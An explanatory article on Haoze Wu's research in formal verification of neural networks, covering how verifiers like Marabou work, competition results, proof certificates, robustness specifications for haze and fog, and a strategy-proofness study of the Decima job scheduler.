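# Haoze Wu on what formal verification can guarantee for AI reliability

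## What is neural network verification, and what does Haoze Wu expect of it?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that applies formal verification to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a given set. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors. Layers of small arithmetic units, called neurons, turn it into another list, such as a score for each possible label. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic, often millions of them, and nobody can tell how the network will behave just by looking at them. Verification could show, for instance, that no sensor reading within a certain range will lead a collision-avoidance system to advise a turn towards the other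 aircraft.

Haoze Wu, a computer scientist at Amherst College in Massachusetts, builds tools for such proofs. In the research overview of his CV, he writes that deep neural networks are "not stable and interpretable enough" for use where the stakes are high. He also criticizes the technology of his own field, automated reasoning, which develops programs that work out what follows logically from a set of statements. These programs, he writes, "struggle with scalability and abstract high-level reasoning". He calls bridging the two fields a promising way to safer and smarter computer systems. UMass Amherst's profile of Wu includes both criticisms, and describes deep learning's weaknesses as "opacity and potential vulnerabilities".

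Wu's papers explain what he means by unstable and opaque. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that changes to an input too small for a person to notice can alter a network's answer. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, which Wu co-wrote, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) write that networks "remain largely opaque and difficult to reason about".

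Wu studied mathematics and philosophy at Davidson College and received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 2024 under Clark Barrett, a specialist in automated reasoning. His dissertation was titled *Bridging the Gap Between Automated Logical Reasoning and Machine Learning*. He goes by Andrew at Amherst but publishes as Haoze, and he is also an affiliated researcher at Broadcom. He uses automated reasoning to verify systems that contain learned parts, and machine learning to improve the reasoning tools. In 2024 he helped organise the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, in which research groups run their verifiers on shared problems, and that May he gave a guest lecture on verification in Stanford's introductory course on AI safety. The evidence for his views consists of research papers, mostly co-written, along with short self-descriptions and the titles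 of talks, so what he states needs to be distinguished from what the work only implies.

### How a verification query works

A verifier receives the network, a set of allowed inputs, and the negation of the property that the user hopes to prove. It uses the negation because it works by searching for a failure. Wu and colleagues write the property as "P_in implies P_out", meaning that whenever the input satisfies the condition P_in, the output satisfies the condition P_out. Together, these conditions form the specification, the precise statement to be proved. The verifier then constrains the value of every neuron. Each neuron must equal the weighted sum of its inputs, passed through its activation function; the input must satisfy P_in; and the output must violate P_out. The verifier checks whether all of these constraints can hold at once.

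If they can, the query is satisfiable, and the satisfying values include a counterexample, a concrete input on which the network breaks the specification. If they cannot, the query is unsatisfiable, so no allowed input breaks the specification and the verifier has proved the property. Elsaleh and colleagues put the same question geometrically, asking whether the network maps any point in an input region into an undesired output region. Linear inequalities usually describe both regions.

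*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example using Marabou, the open-source verifier that Wu helped build. The example checks whether a network's first output can ever be no larger than half its second output when its first input is at least 0.1. The check takes five lines in Marabou's Python interface, which load the network, name its inputs and outputs, add one constraint on the input, add one on the outputs, and run the solver.

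A trained neural network is a fixed piece of arithmetic, so we can prove things about it without understanding why its weights are what they are. Networks are not programs in the usual sense, because a machine produced them, but they "follow a precise sequence of instructions", as Bollig (2026) writes in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*.

The obvious alternative to verification is testing, which runs the network on chosen inputs and compares the results with what they should be. Testing takes little compute, works on networks of any size, and finds failures as real as those a verifier finds. But it doesn't show how the network behaves on inputs that nobody tried. The lecture slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* use a network that reads images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each of the 784 pixels had only two brightness levels, testing every image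 would take 2^784 runs, a number with 237 digits.

Adversarial attacks are a more targeted kind of testing, in which a program searches for an input that makes the network fail. Wu and colleagues describe them as efficient heuristics for disproving a specification. They cannot prove one, because an attack that finds no failure may have missed one. Verifiers also search for failures, and the procedure in the 2022 paper could improve on the results of AutoAttack, a leading attack program, by finding smaller changes to an input that still made the network fail.

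### A worked example

Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y. Both neurons apply the function ReLU, which returns max(0, x): a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative number becomes zero. Neuron a computes ReLU(x), neuron b computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1, so the query is whether some x in that range gives y > 1. The answer is no, because y is the absolute value of x. We can see this by inspection in such a small network, but nobody can do that with thousands of neurons, so the verifier has to derive the answer mechanically.

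The mechanical method that needs the least computation is to calculate a range for each neuron and pass the ranges forward, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, neurons a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct, but it doesn't show whether y can exceed 1. The sum could reach 2 only if both neurons equaled 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval calculation misses this because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x.

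Straight lines keep that fact. Suppose the number z going into a ReLU lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. The graph of the ReLU over that range is flat and then rises, and the straight line joining its two ends lies on or above it everywhere. This gives the upper bound that Wu and colleagues use:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. For neuron a, z is x, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For neuron b, z is −x, so b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the bound for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1.

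Both calculations are forms of bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each neuron's value. A case split can also get the answer, with no approximation, by dividing the query in two according to whether a given ReLU is active (its input is zero or more) or inactive (its input is negative). If x is zero or more, a equals x and b equals 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a equals 0 and b equals −x, so y = −x, which is again at most 1. Neither case allows y > 1, so the query is unsatisfiable.

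If a stricter property requires that y never exceed 0.9, the query becomes satisfiable, and a verifier might return x = 0.95, where y is 0.95. A tester who had tried only x = −0.9, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.9 would have seen all five tests pass.

### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. All three calculations above are sound, including the interval one, whose bound of 2 was loose but correct. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds are incomplete, since they were inconclusive on a property that holds.

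Linear bounds are incomplete too, although they were enough in the earlier example. They fail on a slightly different network, h = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), again with x between −1 and 1. The true maximum of h is ½, at x = ½, but linear bounds cannot rule out that h exceeds 0.6. At x = ½, the line above the first ReLU permits a value of ¾ while the second ReLU may be 0, so the bounds allow h to reach ¾. This point is spurious, because ReLU(½) is ½. Splitting on the sign of x fixes the problem. If x is negative, both ReLUs are 0 and so is h. If x is zero or more, the first ReLU is exactly x, and the second is at least 0 and at least x − ½. So h is at most x and also at most 1 − x, and the smaller of these is never more than ½.

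Replacing each ReLU with straight lines makes verification faster but incomplete, and case splits restore completeness. Most current verifiers combine the two, as Elsaleh and colleagues describe. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole query and stops if they rule out a violation. Otherwise, it splits a ReLU into two cases and computes new bounds for each, which are tighter because one more neuron has become linear. It drops every branch in which the bounds rule out a violation, and it ends when it finds a real counterexample or has no branches left. Marabou works this way, and Wu and colleagues note that bound propagation can also run on its own as an incomplete verifier. The number of possible cases can double with every ReLU, which makes it hard to scale verification to large networks.

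An attack program searches for counterexamples, and it can be used as a verifier by accepting any network for which it finds none. The slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* class attacks as complete but unsound. Under the slides' definition, a method is complete if it accepts every network that satisfies the property. An attack does so because it cannot find a counterexample where none exists. It is unsound because it also accepts some networks that violate the property.

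### How far to trust the answer

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check, and it could be wrong because of a bug in the verifier, which is a large and complicated program. Marabou can therefore produce a certificate with this answer. Wu and colleagues describe it as a tree that records the case splits, with a short piece of arithmetic at the end of each branch that combines the constraints there into a contradiction. For the worked example, the tree would need no branches, because adding a ≤ (x + 1)/2 to b ≤ (1 − x)/2 gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. A separate and much simpler program can repeat that addition. As of 2024, the certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features, and not with its parallel mode.

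Another weakness is that computers store most fractions only approximately and round after each step of a calculation. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, present a new tool for computing bounds and state that its guarantees, like those of the leading existing verifiers, hold only "modulo floating-point rounding". This rounding usually matters little. In the worked example, however, the largest value of y exactly equals the permitted limit, so an error in the last digit might change the verdict. Such an error would not change the verdict if the limit were 1.01.

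Even a flawless proof holds only for this network, this input region and this property. These limits follow from the form of the query in Wu's papers, and each matters in practice. If the weight on neuron b rises from 1 to 1.1, as it easily could with a little further training, y reaches 1.1 at x = −1. The old proof is still correct for the old network, but that network is no longer in use. The proof also covers only inputs between −1 and 1, so it doesn't rule out the original network's output of 3 at x = 3. Anyone relying on the guarantee needs some other reason to believe that real inputs will stay in that range.

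The property is the condition users control most, and the easiest to get wrong. A network that always outputs 0 also satisfies "y never exceeds 1", but it is useless. Ideally, one would prove that a classifier of animal pictures recognises dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but Bollig remarks that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. People therefore have to verify narrower properties that they can write down. Wu teaches this problem in a fall 2025 Amherst course, listed by Five Colleges as *Neural Safety Net*, where students compare definitions of what it means for an AI system to be safe and learn to express them in precise mathematical language before they try to verify anything.

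## How large a network can be verified, and at what cost?

A verifier may take too long to prove even a precisely stated property. Every ReLU that bound propagation cannot fix as active or inactive can double the number of cases, so n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases. The networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a standard test for verifiers, have 300 neurons each. If all 300 were undecided, there would be 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

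Verifiers rarely need to examine more than a tiny fraction of those cases. When researchers first ran the ACAS Xu queries, some took days and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), including Wu, report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools each settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

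Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, which the computer checks by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is open.

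A logic problem called 3-SAT can be built into a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. If false is 0 and true is 1, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones, so one neuron per clause can detect failures. Two more neurons per variable rule out values between 0 and 1, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive between them. Deciding whether any input makes every clause neuron and every one of these differences zero is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

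The 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles in this general way, with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved them all. NP-completeness describes the worst case as problems grow, so it doesn't determine whether a particular network will be hard to verify.

Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a stronger reason for pessimism. It held that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and translations like the one above would have extended that conclusion to networks. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) describes how AI systems refuted the hypothesis, so it can no longer support a claim that verification must take exponential time. The refutation doesn't by itself make verifiers fast, because the new algorithm doesn't settle P versus NP and translating a network into 3-SAT can make the problem much larger.

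### How Marabou searches

Marabou 2.0 first simplifies the query. It repeatedly passes the variables' known ranges through all the constraints, which shows that some ReLUs are always active or always inactive. Those ReLUs become linear and need no case split. Marabou also merges variables that must be equal and removes those that can take only one value. The first version simplified queries the same way, but Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure made the range-passing step about 60 times faster.

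Preprocessing also makes later case splits faster. If a ReLU has input z and output a, then a ≥ 0, a − z ≥ 0, and at least one of a and a − z is zero. Marabou represents a − z as a separate variable, so a case split only has to lower one variable's upper limit to zero. Otherwise each split would add an equation, and the simplex method, the classic procedure for solving linear constraints, would have to rebuild its whole table. Avoiding this cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half.

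Bound propagation comes next, and by default Marabou does it with straight-line bounds of the kind that settled the worked example. It has seven bound-propagation analyses, four of which call an external solver.

If the bounds still allow a violation, Marabou looks for a real counterexample with DeepSoI, the procedure from Wu's 2022 paper on sums of infeasibilities. DeepSoI starts from a solution to the relaxed query, in which linear bounds replace the ReLUs. Such a solution may be spurious, so for each ReLU DeepSoI measures the error as the smaller of a and a − z, and adds up the errors:

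cost = Σ min(aᵢ, aᵢ − zᵢ)

Neither quantity can be negative, so the cost is zero exactly when every ReLU constraint holds, and the solution is then a true counterexample. For example, we can ask whether the earlier network, h = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), can reach 0.6. At the spurious point found earlier, x = ½, the first ReLU outputs ¾ instead of ½, so the cost is ¼. Lowering that output to 0.6 reduces the cost to 0.1. The cost can't go any lower, because the true value of h never exceeds ½.

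The cost is hard to minimise directly because its formula takes the smaller of two terms for each ReLU. DeepSoI therefore picks one of the two terms, which amounts to guessing whether the ReLU is inactive (a = 0) or active (a = z). The cost is then a plain sum that a linear programming solver can minimise. If the result is above zero, DeepSoI changes some of the guesses at random and solves again. It keeps changes that lower the cost and sometimes accepts one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepSoI provably converges to a satisfying assignment if there is one, and in experiments it consistently beat the older Reluplex procedure. When the search stalls, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the cost and repeats the process in both branches.

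Marabou can also spread a query over many processors. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu et al., 2020) describes its split-and-conquer mode, which divides the query into independent parts, assigns them to idle processors, and divides any part that is too hard again. The search can stop once one part yields a counterexample, but a proof requires showing that every part is unsatisfiable. By default, Marabou divides the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on ReLUs. Halving each range once gives 1,024 parts for ten inputs, but 2^784 for a 784-pixel image.

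Wu and colleagues tested Marabou 2.0 against an early version on 745 queries from four applications, including robot navigation and traffic-sign recognition. Each run had one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory was 57 MB, against 604 MB for the early version. The gains were uneven. One navigation query fell from 1,037 seconds to 56, while another rose from 0.2 seconds to 25.5. Because the test compared only two versions of Marabou, it gives little indication of how version 2.0 compared with other tools.

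Marabou came second in the 2023 neural network verification competition and was the best of the tools that ran without a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 594 queries, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses GPUs, solved 721. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a "non-trivial performance gap", especially on larger networks. Marabou came third of eight tools the next year, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

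### What the tools could verify in 2025

Marabou did not compete in 2025, but its team supplied one of the test sets, and three other tools solved all 72 queries in it. α,β-CROWN won the competition again, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a later edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026. The competition's website, VNN-COMP, lists Wu as one of its two report chairs for that edition. The detailed figures below are from 2025.

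α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95%. That rate overstates what the field can do, because 1,080 of the queries concern two tiny classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. All 124 queries that α,β-CROWN did not solve involve image classifiers. The following table shows its results on six test sets, the first four from the main track and the last two from an extended track that fewer teams entered.

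| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

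α,β-CROWN solved every query about VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but only 62.5% of the queries about vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided, while the transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformer queries also exclude any that a simple bound calculation could prove and most of those for which an attack could find a counterexample, so the percentages don't measure how often verification works on a typical image.

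Another test set, ReluSplitter, separates size from difficulty more clearly by rewriting a network to have more undecided neurons while keeping its output the same for every input. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the set's 220 queries, and no other tool solved more than 77.

Each team ran its tool on one rented machine, with a limit of six hours in total for each test set and 100 seconds for each transformer query. "Unsolved" therefore means unsolved within a minute or two on that hardware, and longer runs would presumably solve some of the remaining queries.

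These networks are all far smaller than current language models. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, according to "Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model" (The Next Web, October 2026). That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 13 million times as many as the vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to a language model's. Those transformers were also simplified, with only two or three layers, and were about 60% accurate on images from ten categories.

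The 1,080 easy queries come from a language task in the competition. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons labels the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The verifiers check only the classifier, so they prove nothing about the language model that produced the numbers.

### Can users trust the verifier?

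The competition has shown that verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One test set in 2025 had 50 queries with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof had to be false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, while CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs. The α,β-CROWN team designed this test, which may have helped its own score, but the proofs the other two verifiers claimed were still false.

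Rounding also makes the errors harder to count. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, breaking the specification on one machine and satisfying it on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Under the strict rule, the tool NNV won the CIFAR-100 test set with 190 proofs and no recorded errors. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score for the set fell to zero.

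Marabou has also had this kind of problem. Brix and colleagues, including Wu, disclose in a footnote that the competition version could declare vision-transformer queries unsatisfiable when counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the error, which came from Gurobi, the commercial optimisation program to which Marabou passed those queries.

Proof certificates guard against false proofs. The arithmetic that closes each branch of a certificate uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. If a set of these constraints is contradictory, we can multiply them by certain numbers and add them up to get something impossible, such as 0 ≥ 1. Checking those numbers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may have taken a long search.

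Isac, Barrett and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 benchmarks, the first for these networks, with only a little extra running time. The other 67 were not all failures, because a query with a counterexample cannot have a certificate, and 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries in the 2025 competition had counterexamples. The 113 certificates had more than 1.46 million closed branches in total, an average of about 13,000 each. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of these branches, and a trusted SMT solver, a program for deciding logical and arithmetic constraints, confirmed the rest.

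That leaves the checker as the program to trust. As of 2024, other researchers were building a version with exact arithmetic and a formal proof of its own correctness. The certificates also cover networks of only 300 neurons. Wu has continued to work on proof production, co-authoring a paper on it in 2025, but the competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs. Kaulen and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

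### Can faster tools keep up with larger networks?

Critics can accept this progress and still object that verification won't scale. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, note that the search space grows exponentially with the number of activation neurons. A fixed speedup therefore helps very little. The largest CPU machine in the competition had 64 virtual processors. In the worst case, using all of them instead of one makes up for only six more undecided ReLUs, because 2^6 is 64.

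GPUs have been the most effective answer so far. Bound propagation consists largely of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly, and they can process many branches of the search at once. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design. As of 2024, GPU support was still a planned feature for Marabou. But a GPU's speed is also a fixed factor, so it doesn't answer the objection on its own. Bounds that are quick to compute help more, because they allow a tool to rule out whole branches before they divide further.

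Tighter bounds reduce the growth more directly. The usual method bounds each ReLU separately, so however well it chooses the lines, it cannot rule out combinations of outputs that are individually possible but never occur together, as happened with the network h. A single inequality covering both of that network's ReLUs, a₁ − 2a₂ ≤ ½, would settle the question without any split. Computing such joint bounds for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few neurons, chosen by the same rules that verifiers use to decide where to split. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, this let Marabou solve 49% more queries with 17% less running time.

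Marabou can also avoid repeating work across queries. Many applications require a long series of similar queries about one network, for example to find how far an image can change before its label does. Each time Marabou closes a branch, it finds a conflict, which is a combination of active and inactive ReLUs that cannot occur for the inputs in question. Elsaleh and colleagues save these conflicts for later queries. This is sound if the new query's input region and forbidden output region both lie inside the old ones, because a combination that is impossible for a set of inputs is impossible for any part of that set. In the image example, a conflict found at one radius can therefore be reused at smaller radii but not at larger ones.

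The gains depended on the task. For a neural network that helps to certify a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times. For finding the safe radius around images of handwritten digits, it fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, or 1.35 times. Marabou determined that radius for 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, up from 160, so more than four-fifths remained unsolved even on a small network. On a third task, finding the parts of an image that are enough to determine the network's answer, the final results hardly changed. The baseline in each case was Marabou without the saved conflicts, so these results don't show that it has caught up with the GPU tools. In the worst case, a speedup of 1.9 times lets Marabou handle roughly one more undecided ReLU in the same time.

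Developers can also make the network easier to verify. Some training methods reward a network for having tight bounds, and the 2025 competition included networks trained this way. Developers have to plan for verification before training begins, so these methods don't help with a large model that already exists.

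## Can the properties that matter be written down precisely?

Even a verifier that could handle any network would prove only what its users had managed to write down. For image classifiers, that has mostly been local robustness, the property that a prediction stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) state it this way in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*:

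‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ε ⟹ C(x) = ȳ

Here x̄ is the given image, ȳ is its correct label, C(x) is the label the classifier gives to an image x, and ε is the permitted distance. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the allowed images form a box in which each pixel's value can rise or fall by at most ε.

Interest in local robustness grew after Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that invisible changes to an image could alter the output of even very accurate networks, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), including Wu, recount in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The property is also easy to state. It needs only one labelled picture and a limit on how much the picture may change, so nobody has to define what a dog looks like, and the same formula works for any classifier. The box of allowed images is a set of linear inequalities, which suits verifiers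 well.

However, a robust prediction can still be wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness by comparing the network's outputs with each other, so a network that classifies a stop sign and every nearby image as a speed-limit sign is robust by their definition. The formula above rules this out by requiring the correct label, but it applies only around images that somebody has already labelled.

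The box also leaves out most of what happens to real images. Fog, for example, changes nearly every pixel, and it changes dark ones a lot. Enlarging the box doesn't help, because if brightness runs from 0 to 1, a box with ε = 0.5 around any picture contains the same plain grey image. No classifier could therefore be robust at that distance around both a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat. Wu and his co-authors argue in the 2022 paper that verifiers need specifications that match realistic conditions if their guarantees are to be "meaningful and practically relevant".

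### Haze as a formula

A semantic property uses terms that matter to people, such as fog in an image. Wu has worked on two ways to write such properties for image classifiers, and the simpler is to describe the change with a formula. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour c:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εc

The image is clear at ε = 0 and a solid block of the haze colour at ε = 1. For a given image, x and c are fixed, so every hazy pixel is a linear function of ε. Marabou can therefore search all haze levels from 0 up to some limit for one at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. The allowed images lie on a straight line from the clear image towards the solid colour. That line can be long without including pictures of other things, whereas a large box always includes some.

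DeepCert also has formulas for contrast and blur, but Paterson and colleagues used them only for testing. The contrast formula divides by 1 − ε, so it is not linear in the level of the change.

Their experiments show that robustness to pixel changes is a poor predictor of robustness to haze. They tested two small networks that read speed-limit signs, using Marabou to find the smallest haze level and the smallest pixel change that caused an error on each of 30 images. On one image, both networks failed at a pixel change of 0.002, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. On another image, one network withstood three times the pixel change that the other did, but failed at a lower haze level.

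For all 30 signs, ordinary testing found the same haze level as Marabou. But for a picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, testing put the first error at a haze level of 0.365, while Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network mistook the truck for a car at 0.0723 and 0.15, classified it correctly at 0.18, and failed again at 0.365. The testing program used binary search, which works only if more haze never turns a wrong answer back into a right one.

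Marabou's result is exact for the formula, but the formula applies haze evenly across the image, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze needs more complex models.

### Fog learned from examples

Snow on a street sign has no short formula. In the 2022 paper, on which Wu was one of four equal first authors, a trained network describes the change instead. This generative model, G, takes a clear image and a list of numbers z, which encodes a particular version of the change, and produces an altered image. The specification has two parts:

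S(x̄) = { G(x̄, μ(x̄) + zσ(x̄)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

x ∈ S(x̄) ⟹ C(x) = ȳ

The first line defines the allowed images as everything the generator produces from codes close to the mean. Two further networks, μ and σ, give the mean and standard deviation of the codes for the given image, and δ sets how far from the mean a code may be. The second line requires the correct label for all of these images. To check this, Wu and colleagues feed the generator's output into the classifier, joining the two into one larger network whose input is z. The verifier then looks for a z within the limit that leads to a wrong label.

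One obstacle is that image generators usually end in sigmoid functions, s(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which turn any number into a brightness between 0 and 1. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it linear in each, but no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid linear. Wu and colleagues instead use abstraction refinement, which starts with a rough description of the curve and improves it only where necessary.

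Suppose v lies between −2 and 2. The method first encloses the curve between two straight lines. At v = 0, these allow any output from about 0.33 to 0.67, although the true value is 0.5. As with the ReLU bounds, a proof that uses these lines is sound, but a counterexample may be spurious, such as one with an output of 0.6 at v = 0. The method then adds a new upper bound, a bent line through the true point, such as 0.5 + 0.19v for negative v and 0.5 + 0.25v for positive v. This line never falls below the curve but excludes 0.6, and the verifier tries again. Wu and colleagues prove that a line with one bend can always exclude such a point. They add at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and double the limit each round after that, because a generator for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 sigmoids and describing all of them finely would overwhelm the verifier.

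The refinement modestly improved results on learned changes. With one pair of networks, it raised the average δ that Marabou could certify for fog from 0.273 to 0.287. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could certify for several changes, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
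|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An uncertified image may have a counterexample, or the verifier may have timed out. The rows are also hard to compare because each generator has its own scale for δ. Even the larger values of δ cover only part of what the generator learned. If the codes follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, a single number in the code falls within 0.1 standard deviations of its mean about 8% of the time, and within 0.5 about 38% of the time. For a code with several numbers, the chance that all of them fall within the same range is smaller.

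The proofs did show a difference between two classifiers that their accuracy figures had not. The classifiers, trained by different methods, were 78.7% and 79.5% accurate on slanted digits from the generator. But at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could certify 37.0% of the images tested for the first and 73.8% for the second.

Wu and colleagues note that the value of such a proof depends on how well the generator matches real conditions. They answer that a failed proof produces an image, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This inspection can reveal that the generator produces unrealistic images, but not that it leaves something out. If the generator never learned dense fog, the proof can succeed and there is no image to inspect.

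Wu and colleagues also cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter that a well-trained generator of this kind will, with high probability, produce something close to any real example of the change. They add that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice, and even a close match may leave the real image just outside the set that the proof covers. The size of the mismatch remains unclear from the experiments, because the generators learned from fog and other changes created by a program. Wu and colleagues want people to keep checking both the generated images and the counterexamples, much as industrial verification teams revise their specifications with product teams.

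Few others have worked on this kind of property. The Marabou team submitted a version with slanted digits to the 2024 verification competition, where Brix and colleagues described robustness to real-world shifts as "less studied" than robustness to small pixel changes.

### Can users cheat a job scheduler?

Some networks take inputs that people can interpret directly. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could write rules such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, never advise that the way is clear". Wu led a study of Decima, another network with interpretable inputs, which schedules users' jobs on a computing cluster.

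In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) asked whether the job scheduler Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misreporting what those jobs need. Each job consists of stages, some of which must wait for others. Decima is a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between stages. It scores every stage that is ready to run, and the cluster runs the highest-scoring stage next.

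To state this exactly, take a particular set of jobs and a user whose job would not be chosen next. Let each ready stage i of that job have a true total duration dᵢ and a true number of tasks tᵢ. The user may report any d′ᵢ and t′ᵢ such that:

dᵢ ≤ d′ᵢ ≤ 20dᵢ, tᵢ ≤ t′ᵢ ≤ 20tᵢ, and d′ᵢ/t′ᵢ ≥ dᵢ/tᵢ

The user can exaggerate both figures up to twentyfold, as long as the average task doesn't appear shorter than it is. The property holds if none of these reports gives a stage of the user's job the highest score, even if the network's scores change or it chooses a different job. All the conditions are linear because the true values are known constants. The numbers the user reports are the network's inputs and the scheduling decision is its output, so no generator or model of the world is needed.

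The networks in these queries had 140 layers and typically between 6,000 and 11,000 neurons with an activation function. Wu and colleagues checked 298 cases with a purpose-built tool called vegas. They report that the property held in 257 cases and failed in 20, with 28 undecided. These three counts add up to 305, so at least one of the reported figures is slightly off, but the tool proved the property in about 85% of cases and disproved it in about 7%. The study deliberately picked moments when the two leading jobs had similar scores and a lie was most likely to work, so neither percentage is an estimate for everyday use.

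Because a lie that fails at first may still work a few steps later, Wu and colleagues also checked whether exaggerating up to tenfold could get a job scheduled within the next five decisions. They proved that it could not in 22 of 30 cases, again chosen to be hard, and found a successful lie in the other 8. They conclude that Decima's training may need to change. Simple schedulers such as first-in-first-out don't have this weakness.

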